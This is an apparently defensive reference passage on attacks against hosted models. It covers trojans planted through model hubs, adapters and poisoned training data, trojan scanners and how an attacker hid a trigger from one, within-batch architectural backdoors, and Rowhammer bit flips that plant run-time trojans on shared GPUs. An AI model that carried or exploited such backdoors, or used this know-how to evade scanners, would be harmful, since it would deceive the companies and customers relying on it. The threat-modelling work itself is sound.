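The simplest route into a service is a public model hub, a website where people share trained models. A company that downloads a model has to trust the hub to deliver the right file, as well as trusting the uploader and everyone who altered the model earlier. Third parties often convert a well-known model to another format or upload a fine-tuned version, and even an honest original developer may have no control over these copies. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that this redistribution is a bigger risk than rogue employees at the leading laboratories, where colleagues review changes to the code. A digital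 signature can show who published a file, but not whether that person is honest.

A company that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model has to trust the contractor, who has to trust the people who supply the training examples. An attacker who works for the data supplier could therefore trojan the model without having access to it.

An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that changes how a large model behaves. In the common LoRA method, the developer leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

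$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers for this matrix, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. An adapter this small can still hold a trojan. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted working trojans in language models both with LoRA and by retraining all the weights. A company that verifies its base model and then loads a stranger's adapter has to trust the stranger as much as the base model's publisher. On a host that serves many customers from one base model, each with their own adapter, the trojan affects only requests that use the trojaned adapter.

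Some providers let customers upload their own models, which requires trusting those customers. A trojan in the uploaded weights misleads only people who use that model, so it poses little risk to other tenants, but the rest of the file poses a greater one.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes trojaned weights from ordinary malware in a model file. An attacker can hide a program in the file or its metadata that runs as soon as the server loads the model. This would at least make the uploader a co-located attacker, who could then try Rowhammer or a flaw in the container software against other tenants. A trojan in the weights consists of numbers that the server multiplies like any others. Because it runs no program of its own, a malware scanner can miss it. Inspecting the weights would not find malware hidden elsewhere in the file.

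Whichever of these routes the trojan takes, someone still has to send the service an input containing the trigger. A run-time trojan avoids the supply chain, but the attacker has to reach the server's memory.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish almost anything. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

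In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned training documents were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

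With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, and an increase of 50 is already noticeable. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text, which included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models had. The attack probably worked despite the extra clean text because larger models also learn more from each example.

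The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly affected how often the attack succeeded. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

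These experiments do not show that 250 web pages can trojan a commercial chatbot. The developer's filters might remove the pages before training. After pretraining, developers also train a language model further to make it helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a trojan planted during pretraining survives a realistic version of this. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a trojan. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which trojans survived safety training, but the researchers in that work had not planted them during pretraining. The behaviours tested were also simple, and teaching a model to carry out a particular harmful task might take more examples than teaching it to write gibberish.

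Trojans planted during pretraining can work in somewhat larger models. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models with up to 24 billion parameters, deliberately added harmless triggers that make the models switch languages. According to *LLM Forensics* (2026), these triggers succeed up to 99% of the time.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Gaperon that respond to the triggers. They compared the ten attention heads (components that relate words to one another) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. The reported overlap corresponds to three to six shared heads. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, had found neurons in their road-sign models that responded only to the trigger. A trojan that shares parts with ordinary skills is probably harder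 to remove without harming those skills.

A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes research in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, and other research in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. A company could thoroughly test a model with the second kind of trigger, find nothing, and then activate the trojan by fine-tuning the model for its own task.

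### Scanning a model for trojans

A company that can't fully trust a model's publisher may try to inspect the model. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded a programme on this problem for several years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but in large models the trojan's traces get lost among the other weights. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that would activate a trojan. It needs much more computation but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

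Inversion suits classifiers because they have few possible answers. For the road-sign classifier, the company could take each class in turn and look for a small pattern that makes the model assign most photographs to that class. But Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that the number of possible outputs from a language model grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible answers of ten tokens.

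A scan can also find a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn faulty shortcuts from honest data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these "natural trojans" in the same way as planted ones. Whether someone planted the trigger may not matter much to a company deciding whether to use the model, but it matters a lot for deciding whether the publisher is malicious. If a scan finds a planted trojan, no known method reliably removes it without damaging the model.

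Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft extract the trigger from the model itself instead of searching all possible triggers. Trojaned language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the researchers gave a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. The output often included poisoned examples with the trigger. Their program then collected recurring phrases and tested each one for three signs of a trigger: the model's output becomes more predictable, it differs strongly from the normal output, and there is little attention from the rest of the prompt to the phrase.

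The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often activates the trojan. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 trojaned models that gave a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean-model result is only limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

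The method also depends on the trigger being a phrase that the model memorises. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trojan, and that text would not have activated it. The test used only one of the scanner's text-generation settings, so the complete scanner might have done better.

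In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) analysed the weights of 14 trojaned language models without running them and recovered part of the trigger in all 14. But when the attacker knew which layers the method examined, planted the trojan in later layers and disguised the examined ones, the method recovered the trigger in none of 16 models. In the eight models where the disguise was random noise, the trojan still worked every time. Both original models were small, with fewer than 400 million parameters, and Khilar worked alone, so other researchers still need to confirm the method. As with the prompt defences that Nasr and colleagues re-examined, a perfect score against an attacker who ignores the defence is little evidence that it will work against one who studies it.

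### Trojans that reach other customers' requests

An ordinary trojan affects only the request that contains the trigger. In 2025, Küchler and colleagues showed how to build a trojan that also affects other customers' requests. It is an architectural backdoor, which changes the model's computation f and can leave the weights θ unchanged.

The attack exploits batching. Even when requests share a batch, each customer's answer should depend only on that customer's input:

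$$y_i = f(x_i;\theta)$$

Küchler and colleagues added a few operations to the model's description that check each request for a trigger. If one request contains it, they let data pass from that request to another in the same batch, so the victim's answer becomes

$$y_i = f(x_i, x_j;\theta)$$

where x_j is the attacker's request. Hayes and colleagues had produced a similar leak by crowding a sub-network, but only in mixture-of-experts models and under favourable conditions. The architectural version works in other designs as well, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the victim asked.

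The attacker must first get the altered model into the service, by any of the routes above, and then send the trigger as an ordinary customer. One version of the attack gives the victim the answer to the attacker's request, and another sends the attacker a copy of the victim's answer, which breaches confidentiality. Because both versions only move data from one place to another, the researchers treated their success as certain and did not measure it.

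A third version steers the victim's answer in a chosen direction. Küchler and colleagues tested it on three language models with 100 text samples. The table shows how often the best version of each attack succeeded, with the unaltered model's rate in brackets.

| Effect on the victim's answer | Gemma, 2 billion | Qwen2-VL, 2 billion | Apertus, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains "sorry", as in a refusal | 100% (0%) | 100% (29%) | 100% (11%) |
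| threatens to report the customer | 99% (2%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| repeats the customer's question | 93% (8%) | 100% (6%) | 99% (5%) |

The attack's success depended heavily on which layers the researchers altered. For Gemma, the threat appeared in from 3% to 99% of answers, depending on the layers. This is only a minor obstacle, because an attacker can try all the layers before publishing the model.

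Targeting a particular customer is much harder, because the server decides which requests go together. If it picks batches of eight at random from 1,000 waiting requests, the attacker's request has a 0.7% chance of sharing a batch with a given customer's. An attacker who will accept any victim, for example to spread a fraudulent message, doesn't have this problem. Customers are safe from the attack if the server never batches their requests with anyone else's.

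Architectural backdoors are easier to rule out than trojans in the weights, because they have to appear in the model's description. Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that traces which customers' data can influence each output. They applied it to 1,680 model files from Hugging Face and proved that 361 kept requests separate for the input sizes they checked. The program can't handle every kind of model and gave no clear result for 1,050 of the files.

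The other 269 files let requests influence each other, apparently by accident. These models quantise values while they run, setting the step size from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. An extreme value in one customer's request therefore changes how coarsely the model rounds the other customers' values in that batch. The researchers think this leak would be difficult to exploit.

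## Can a trojan be put into a model that is already running?

Researchers have used Rowhammer to plant trojans in image classifiers already loaded in memory. To create such a run-time trojan, an attacker on the same machine flips some bits in a clean model's weights, so that the model stays about as accurate as before but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears.

### Choosing the flips and the trigger together

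Someone who trojans a model before deployment can retrain millions of weights. A run-time attacker has the same two goals, normal accuracy and a working trigger, but can flip only a few bits:

$$\min_{\theta',\,\tau} \; L\big(f(x;\theta'),\,t\big) + \lambda\, L\big(f(x\oplus\tau;\theta'),\,t^{*}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\theta,\theta') \le k$$

This attack combines the trojan builder's objective with DeepHammer's limit of k flipped bits. The attacker also searches for the trigger τ, because a few flips can rarely make a model respond to an arbitrary pattern such as a yellow square. The attacker uses gradients to compute a pattern that strongly activates certain neurons, then flips bits so that these neurons raise the score of the wrong label.

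Planting a trojan requires much more precision than causing indiscriminate damage. CoarseHammer, an example of an indiscriminate attack, can use a flip in any bit of the parameters it targets. To plant a trojan, the attacker must change particular weights in a particular direction and avoid other flips that would lower accuracy or weaken the trigger. The attacker must also know the weights to plan the flips, so the run-time trojans described here all assume white-box knowledge.

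### The Targeted Bit Trojan

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) proposed the first method of this kind, the Targeted Bit Trojan. It changes only the classifier's last layer, which turns the outputs of the preceding neurons into a score for each class. The attacker finds the neurons with the most influence on the target class and computes a trigger that makes them respond strongly. The attacker then retrains a copy of the weights between those neurons and the target class, using images with and without the trigger, and flips the bits in the running model that differ from the retrained copy.

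The main test used an 8-bit ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes with 91.9% accuracy. Its weights take up 88 million bits. The trigger was a patch covering about a tenth of the image.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Accuracy on clean images | Images with the trigger given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| 24 | 84 | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| 97 | 413 | 89.1% | 93.2% |
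| 188 | 803 | 89.2% | 95.6% |

The best-known result is a 92% success rate with 84 bit flips, but those flips also lowered the model's accuracy by almost ten percentage points. A company that retested its classifier would probably notice. Keeping the drop below three points took 413 flips.

With about 150 changed weights, the attack's success rate ranged from 80.8% to 99.2%, depending on the target class. For the hardest class, moving the trigger from the bottom right of the image to the top left raised the success rate to 96.4%.

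Rakin and colleagues made these flips in software and assumed that Rowhammer could reproduce them. They showed that flipping a small share of a model's bits can insert a trojan, but they did not show that an attacker could flip those bits in real memory.

### At most one chosen flip per memory page

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on real memory chips in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*. In the final version of the paper (2023), they reported hammering 128 MB of DDR3 memory and finding about 382,000 weak cells, 0.036% of the total.

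Weak cells are a particular problem for an attacker who needs several flips close together. The operating system places a model in memory one page at a time, and each page holds 32,768 bits. To flip r chosen bits in the same page of weights, the attacker needs a page of memory with weak cells at all r positions. If each of N pages has n weak cells at random positions among its S bits, the chance that at least one page fits is

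$$P = 1-\left(1-\prod_{i=0}^{r-1}\frac{n-i}{S-i}\right)^{N}$$

Tol and colleagues used n = 34 and N = 32,768. With these values, a match for one chosen bit is almost certain, but the chance is about 3% for two bits and 0.003% for three. These figures are too high, because 34 is about three times the average number of weak cells per page in the memory they hammered, and the formula ignores the direction of each flip.

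This is a serious problem for the Targeted Bit Trojan, because the last layer of a small classifier fits into one page. Tol and colleagues used Rakin's method to plan between 44 and 210 flips for each of three such classifiers, but their memory hardware could produce only one of the planned flips in each case. The attack's success rate fell from 95.4% to 4.7% on ResNet-20 and from 89.7% to 8.4% on ResNet-32. On ResNet-18, the remaining flip still worked on 48.1% of images.

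Their own method spreads the flips across the whole model. It divides the weights into groups that each cover at least one page, then picks the most influential weight in each group. It adjusts these weights together with the trigger, and reduces each change to a single bit. All the models in the table used 8-bit weights:

| Model | Classes | Flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success with the trigger |
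|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 10 | 10 | 91.8% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| ResNet-32 | 10 | 95 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 99 | 93.1% | 90.7% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 1,000 | 1,463 | 73.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 1,475 | 76.1% | 68.9% | 96.2% |

Tol and colleagues report running the attack with real Rowhammer on DDR4 memory. However, they also write that they obtained the results by keeping only the flips that matched their map of weak cells, so some of these figures may be calculated rather than measured. The results for Rakin's method were probably calculated this way too.

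The ten-flip attack on ResNet-20 is the most practical of the five. Hammering takes about 0.4 seconds per flip, or four seconds in total. Attacking ResNet-50 would take about ten minutes and lower its accuracy by seven percentage points, which a company might notice.

Restarting the service may not remove such a trojan. The operating system keeps recently read files in memory, and Tol and colleagues attacked this cached copy of the model file. Because Rowhammer bypasses the operating system, the system has no record of the change and may give the altered copy to the restarted service. The bit flips disappear only when the system reads the file from disk again.

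### Unplanned flips and paused programs

Hammering a row often flips bits that the attacker did not choose. Tol and colleagues saw about four extra flips per targeted page and found that these did little harm because their models used 8-bit weights. In a floating-point model, an unplanned flip in an exponent could ruin the accuracy that the attacker wants to preserve.

The *ROBBIN* attack accounts for these extra flips. The attacker first records every flip that hammering causes in each vulnerable page of memory. A program then uses a copy of the model to try different pages of weights on those memory pages, and keeps the combinations that strengthen the trojan without lowering accuracy too far. The researchers tested this on three DDR4 chips, with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 classifiers in both floating-point and 8-bit formats. The trigger worked on close to 90% of images, and accuracy on clean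 images stayed above 83%. Clean versions of these classifiers scored about 92% in Tol's experiments, so making the attack reliable across chips seems to lower accuracy.

*BridgeHammer* uses the same planning method against a processor with an integrated GPU, which reads the weights directly from main memory. On average across six combinations of classifier and number format, the trigger worked on 88.9% of images, and accuracy on clean images was 86.3%.

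The BridgeHammer attacker has to pause the victim's program twice, once to move the weights onto weak cells and once to hammer them. An unprivileged Linux program can normally pause only programs that belong to the same user. The attacker must also be able to read the victim's model file. Tenants of a well-run cloud service should have neither ability, so the experiment better represents an attacker who already runs code under the victim's account.

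### One flip in a floating-point model

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips needed to one. Their attack, OneFlip, works on full-precision models, which store weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. They estimate that earlier run-time trojans, which mostly target quantised models, need roughly ten to a hundred flips. One such trojan is the hardly perceptible trojan of 2022, whose trigger people are unlikely to notice.

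OneFlip targets a weight in the last layer. Suppose the road-sign classifier has a neuron whose weight for "speed limit" is 0.75. Flipping the top exponent bit would make the weight astronomically large and ruin every answer, but flipping a lower exponent bit can double it to 1.5. The attacker then computes a trigger that raises the neuron's output, for example from 0.1 to 10. The neuron's contribution to the "speed limit" score is its output times the weight:

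| Input | Before the flip (weight 0.75) | After the flip (weight 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary photograph (output 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| photograph with the trigger (output 10) | 7.5 | 15 |

The flip alone barely affects the model's output on ordinary photographs. The trigger alone is not enough to make the model choose "speed limit", because the neuron also contributes to the other classes' scores. If its weight for "yield" is 0.8, then before the flip the trigger adds 8 to the "yield" score and only 7.5 to the "speed limit" score. After the flip, the trigger adds far more to "speed limit" than to "yield".

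Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four classifiers. For comparison, they tried to produce the target label with a universal adversarial pattern, which requires no bit flip.

| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Points lost | Success of OneFlip | Success of the pattern alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | photographs, 10 classes | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 44.2% |
| VGG-16 | German traffic signs, 43 classes | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 28.5% |
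| PreAct-ResNet-18 | photographs, 100 classes | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 34.4% |
| ViT-B-16 | photographs, 1,000 classes | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 56.3% |

The accuracy losses are too small for an ordinary test to reveal. OneFlip's trigger produced the target label on at most 14.3% of images without the bit flip, and the flip produced that label on at most 10.2% without the trigger. Both figures are from the ten-class model, where about 10% of images would get that label anyway.

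The researchers used one machine with Samsung DDR3 memory and another with Hynix DDR4, and found 22,918 weak cells in total. They report reproducing existing techniques for flipping a chosen bit on both types of memory. They do not say which of the flips behind the success rates were made in memory and which in software, so the table is best read as showing the effect of flipping the correct bit. *ROBBIN* argues that attacks like OneFlip are less reliable in practice, because hammering also flips other bits and each memory chip has its own pattern of weak cells.

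OneFlip needs only one bit flip, which makes a match with a weak cell much more likely. Of the cells that Li and colleagues found, 11,660, or about half, flip from 0 to 1, the direction OneFlip needs. If each machine had half of those 11,660 cells, at random positions within memory pages, any given position would have a match about 16% of the time. The traffic-sign model had at least 27 candidate weights for each target class, so the chance of at least one match would be about 99%. The true chance is lower, because some candidates reduce accuracy too much or do not respond well enough to a trigger.

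To use OneFlip, an attacker needs all the model's weights and some sample images. The researchers used 1,024 images. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may struggle to get onto the right machine.

Public models are more exposed, but a company that adapts one usually retrains the last layer, which is the layer OneFlip attacks. Li and colleagues tested whether further training would stop the attack. On the ten-class model, the average success rate of their prepared flips and triggers fell to about 13%, but the best combination still worked on more than 99% of images. An attacker who cannot see the retrained weights would have to find that combination by testing them one by one. The retraining was also mild and kept the same classes. A company that uses the model for a new task replaces the last layer, which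 removes the weight that the prepared flip would change.

OneFlip relies on the large change in value that a single bit flip can cause in a floating-point number, so it does not apply directly to quantised models. Researchers have since reported a different trojan for those models that also needs only one bit flip.

### Flips during training

An attacker can also flip bits while a company is training the model. DeepVenom, a 2024 attack that Li and colleagues compared with OneFlip, plants a trojan during fine-tuning. In their tests, it needed an average of 21 to 39 flips, depending on the model, and its trigger worked on about 97% of images.

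The company then saves the altered weights, which makes the trojan permanent. However, the company can scan the finished model for trojans before deploying it, whereas a scan at that stage would miss a trojan inserted at run time. The attacker must also share the machine used for training. If the road-sign company trains its classifier on its own computers and rents cloud hardware only to serve it, a cloud tenant cannot carry out this attack.

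Some attackers act both before and after deployment. In the TBA attack described by Li and colleagues, the attacker manipulates training so that one later bit flip will make the model misread a particular input. The attacker needs influence over the training and access to the serving machine. The attack is less flexible than a trojan because it affects only the input chosen in advance.

### What still separates the attacks

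Yao and colleagues distinguished bit flips from the other two attacks by their effects, a distinction that does not hold for run-time trojans. If the road-sign classifier labels a stop sign with an odd sticker as a speed limit but gets every other sign right, the sticker may be an adversarial input that fools a clean model, or it may be the trigger for a trojan. The publisher may have planted that trojan, or another tenant may have created it by flipping a bit while the model was running. Bit flips that weaken an open language model's refusal training also blur the distinction.

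The time of the attack and the access it requires still differ:

| Attack | When the attacker acts | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| indiscriminate bit flips | while the service runs | a program on the serving machine |
| run-time trojan | while the service runs | a program on the serving machine, the weights, and a way to get the trigger into an input |
| trojan planted by flips during training | while the company trains the model | a program on the training machine, and a way to get the trigger into an input |
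| trojaned model from a supplier | before the company installs the model | influence over the model or its training data, and a way to get the trigger into an input |
| adversarial input | when someone makes a request | a way to get crafted material into an input |

A run-time trojan is therefore one of the hardest of these attacks to carry out. An attacker who can persuade the company to install a trojaned file does not need Rowhammer and can choose almost any trigger. A run-time attacker has to use a trigger that suits the model and the available weak memory cells. In these experiments, the researchers added the trigger patterns to image files, so the results do not show that a printed trigger on a real road sign would work.

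## Which attack fits which kind of service?

How a company hosts its model largely determines which of these attacks it needs to worry about. The table compares the three attacks in their simplest forms.

| | Parameter corruption after deployment | Adversarial input | Trojaned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | while the service runs | when someone makes a request | before the company installs the model |
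| Access | a program on the machine that holds the model | a way to get crafted material into an input | influence over the model or its training data, and a way to get the trigger into an input |
| Knowledge of the model | all the weights | none, though it saves queries | full, because the attacker builds or alters the model |
| Whose answers go wrong | every customer's | those to requests with the crafted material | those to requests with the trigger |
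| After the server reloads the model | the correct weights return | the input still works | the trojan is still there |
| Cost of a failed attempt | from nothing to a crashed GPU | the price of a query | an upload that nobody installs |

The knowledge row is accurate for DeepHammer but not for all bit-flip attacks. DeepHammer's attacker has to know all the weights and, according to Yao and colleagues, have read access to the victim's model file. A tenant in a separate virtual machine normally doesn't have that access. But a CoarseHammer attacker needs to know only the architecture, and a JITterFlip attacker only the compiler version. An attacker who plants a trojan by poisoning web text doesn't need to know anything about the models later trained on it.

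The row on which customers get wrong answers also has exceptions. A run-time trojan affects only inputs that contain the trigger, and an adversarial input can affect other customers' answers when requests share a batch or a cache.

Reloading the model restores its weights, unless the operating system supplies an altered copy cached in memory. Yao and colleagues found that a reboot can reverse the direction a cell flips but does not move the weak cells, so the attacker doesn't have to search for them again.

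The consequences of a failed bit flip depend mainly on ECC. With ECC off, a flip in the wrong place usually has no noticeable effect, and the attacker can try again. With ECC on, an uncorrectable error on a card like the A6000 stops every program on the GPU, including the attacker's. Lin and colleagues explain that the GPU then retires the affected memory row and replaces it with a spare at the next reset, so the attacker loses the weak cells in that row. After nine such errors in one memory bank, or 512 across the card, the card can run out of spares and qualify for return to the manufacturer as defective. Much of the damage from a failed attack therefore falls on the card's owner. A failed adversarial input cost only about a quarter of a cent at the price in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment.

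### How NIST and MITRE classify the attacks

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies adversarial inputs as evasion attacks and trojans as poisoning attacks. For generative models, it treats prompt injection separately. It has no separate class for bit flips in memory because it leaves attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity, but it does cover the resulting loss of integrity or availability.

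MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the US, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS has entries for evading a model, prompt injection, poisoning training data and publishing poisoned models. Bit flips most closely match the entry on manipulating a model, which includes changing its weights. That entry describes the changed weights but not the memory fault that causes the change, which belongs in a catalogue of ordinary computer attacks.

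A company that bases its list of threats on either document will easily find adversarial inputs and trojans, but it could miss Rowhammer. The team that secures the model and the team that secures the machines may each assume that the other has dealt with it.

### How providers share out GPUs

Kubernetes gives each program a whole GPU by default, so programs share one only if an administrator sets this up. NVIDIA's example configuration divides each GPU into four shares, and AWS recommends between two and eight.

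In Amazon EKS, AWS's managed version of Kubernetes, that administrator works for the customer. The programs sharing a time-sliced GPU therefore usually belong to a single AWS customer. They may belong to unrelated parties if the customer is a hosting company that sells space on its cluster.

According to AWS, time-slicing is not available in EKS Auto Mode, in which AWS manages more of the cluster. One setup limits sharing to a single namespace, a named section of a cluster that often belongs to one team. Another, still experimental and off by default, lets programs from different namespaces share a GPU. Neither setup adds memory isolation. AWS also warns that a program's assigned share affects only where Kubernetes places the program, not how much of the GPU it can use.

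NVIDIA makes much stronger promises for MIG, its hardware partitioning. For cloud providers, it writes that MIG "ensures one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". On its product page for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, it calls each instance "fully isolated", with its own high-bandwidth memory.

Many smaller cards do not support MIG, including those in AWS's g5, g6 and g6e machines. AWS gives this as one reason to use time-slicing. An operator with such a card must either pay for a whole GPU or accept shared memory.

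NVIDIA and AWS disagree about whether an administrator can combine time-slicing with MIG. NVIDIA's instructions include time-slicing a MIG instance, but AWS says time-slicing has no effect on one and recommends MPS, another NVIDIA tool for running several programs on a GPU.

Whether ECC is on depends on the type of memory. On cards with GDDR6, it is optional and, according to Lin and colleagues, off by default. AWS and Google Cloud let customers turn it off from inside their virtual machines. The A100, H100, B100 and RTX 5090, the last of which uses the newer GDDR7, have a further layer of ECC inside the memory chips that is on by default.

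This documentation covers customers who manage their own cluster. Customers who buy only answers, priced per request, cannot learn from it how many others use the same GPU or whether ECC is on. Lin and colleagues think tenants' data could also end up in the same memory bank on serverless platforms, which start programs on demand and may run several on different parts of one GPU. Companies rarely publish their rules for placing programs on GPUs, so a customer usually has to ask.

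Some shared services are more open about their hardware. OSG, which coordinates a pool of shared computers for researchers, publishes a list of its GPU models. In a security notice about GPUThor, OSG (2026) noted that this list had included two cards with GDDR6 memory, the A10 and the RTX 2080 Ti, but that NVIDIA had not confirmed either as vulnerable.

### Which attackers each service has

The table applies the four attackers from the start of this reference (the customer, the co-located tenant, the publisher and the insider) to five common kinds of service.

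| Service | Customer | Co-located tenant | Publisher | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed model on the provider's own hardware | black-box | none, if no outside code runs there | only through training data | at the provider |
| open-weight model on a rented whole GPU | white-box | only in the host's main memory | yes | at the company and the cloud provider |
| open-weight model on a time-sliced GPU | white-box | yes | yes | at the company and the cloud provider |
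| open-weight model on a partitioned GPU | white-box | yes, but in separate GPU memory | yes | at the company and the cloud provider |
| host for customers' uploaded models | depends on the model | yes, if uploads can include code | every uploader | at the host |

**A closed model on the provider's own hardware** is open to adversarial inputs, because any customer can send them. A bit-flip attack can't start, because the attacker has no program running on the machine. Nobody outside the company supplies the weights, so an outsider who wants to plant a trojan has to poison the training data, and nobody has shown that such a trojan would survive a commercial developer's full training.

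This changes if the service lets customers run code, for example in a sandbox where a language model can test the programs it writes. If the sandbox is on the machine that holds the weights, a malicious customer becomes a co-located attacker. A provider can avoid this by running sandboxes on other machines.

**An open-weight model on a rented whole GPU** has weights that anyone can download, so a customer can prepare adversarial inputs on a private copy, and a co-located attacker would know which bits to flip. No other tenant's data is in the GPU's memory, which rules out attacks like GPUHammer. But other customers' virtual machines may still share the host's main memory, which JITterFlip corrupts.

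The company can also run an attacker's code without knowing it. TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gives the example of a package that a training script downloads. If the package is malicious, it is already on the right machine to attempt an attack on page tables.

**The same model on a time-sliced GPU.** All four attackers are present, and the co-located tenant shares GPU memory with the victim. The first precondition likely to fail is the presence of weak cells in that memory. Cards known to have them include the four workstation models on which GPUThor produced flips and, according to Sims in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, the RTX 3060. GPUThor produced no flips on the newer generation of GDDR6 cards that Lin and colleagues tested, so a hostile tenant on one of those would need a different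 attack to alter the weights.

If the card has weak cells, the attacker must still get past ECC and get the weights or a page table onto a weak cell.

**A partitioned GPU.** MIG is designed never to put two tenants' data in the same memory bank, so a co-located tenant can run code on the same GPU but cannot hammer the victim's rows. No published experiment has broken this separation. However, GPUBreach lists its attack's effect on MIG as unknown, so the isolation NVIDIA promises has not been seriously tested against attacks on page tables. Tenants of different instances may also share the host's main memory.

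The risk to a host that runs customers' uploaded models depends on what it accepts. Some hosts take only weights for architectures they already support and run them with their own software. An uploader to such a host can supply a trojaned model but cannot run the GPU program that a Rowhammer attack needs.

Other hosts accept a whole container or a model file that can include code. Any uploader could then be a co-located attacker, and other customers' safety depends on how the host divides its GPUs. OSG tells the operators in its pool to prioritize shared systems where users can run any GPU program, and these hosts fit that description.

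### A hospital moves its classifier to a shared GPU

Suppose a hospital uses an image classifier to flag signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. The hospital made the classifier by retraining the last layers of ResNet-50, a public model, on its own images. The classifier stores its weights as 16-bit numbers and runs on an A6000 GPU that the hospital rents through a contractor. The GPU is idle most of the time, so the contractor moves the classifier to another A6000 with four time-sliced shares and gives the other three shares to other customers.

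An administrator describes a similar arrangement in *Expected behavior with NVIDIA GPU Operator and time-slicing on server*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum. Several teams want to run language-model applications on a server with four A40 GPUs. The applications idle until a request arrives, and the A40 doesn't support MIG, so the administrator divided each GPU into ten shares. Those teams seem to work for the same organisation, whereas the hospital's new neighbours are strangers.

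The move changes some of the hospital's risks but not others:

| Attack | On the whole GPU | On the time-sliced GPU |
|---|---|---|
| someone alters an X-ray before it reaches the classifier | possible | possible, and easier if a neighbour steals the weights |
| the public model contains a trojan | possible | unchanged |
| an insider replaces the model file | possible | unchanged |
| a neighbour flips bits in the weights | not possible | possible with ECC off, very difficult with it on |
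| a neighbour plants a run-time trojan | not possible | possible in principle |
| a neighbour crashes the GPU or uses up its memory | not possible | possible |

An adversarial X-ray has to come from someone who handles the image between the scanner and the classifier, such as a clinic that wants to bill for unnecessary treatment. The clinic can alter the image whether or not the GPU is shared. A trojan in the public model also works the same way after the move. Its trigger could be shaped like one of the small lead letters that radiographers routinely place in the picture to mark left and right, so it might not attract attention.

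Sharing a GPU can still make the adversarial X-ray easier to craft. The hospital's retrained layers are private, but a neighbour who used GPUBreach could read them from GPU memory and pass them to someone with access to the images.

The new risk from bit flips depends heavily on ECC. With ECC off, the classifier's 46 MB of weights would cover up to 160 useful weak cells at GPUThor's rate. With ECC on, there might be 12 such places on the whole 48 GB card. The expected number that fall within the classifier's memory is

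$$12 \times \frac{46\ \text{MB}}{48{,}000\ \text{MB}} \approx 0.01$$

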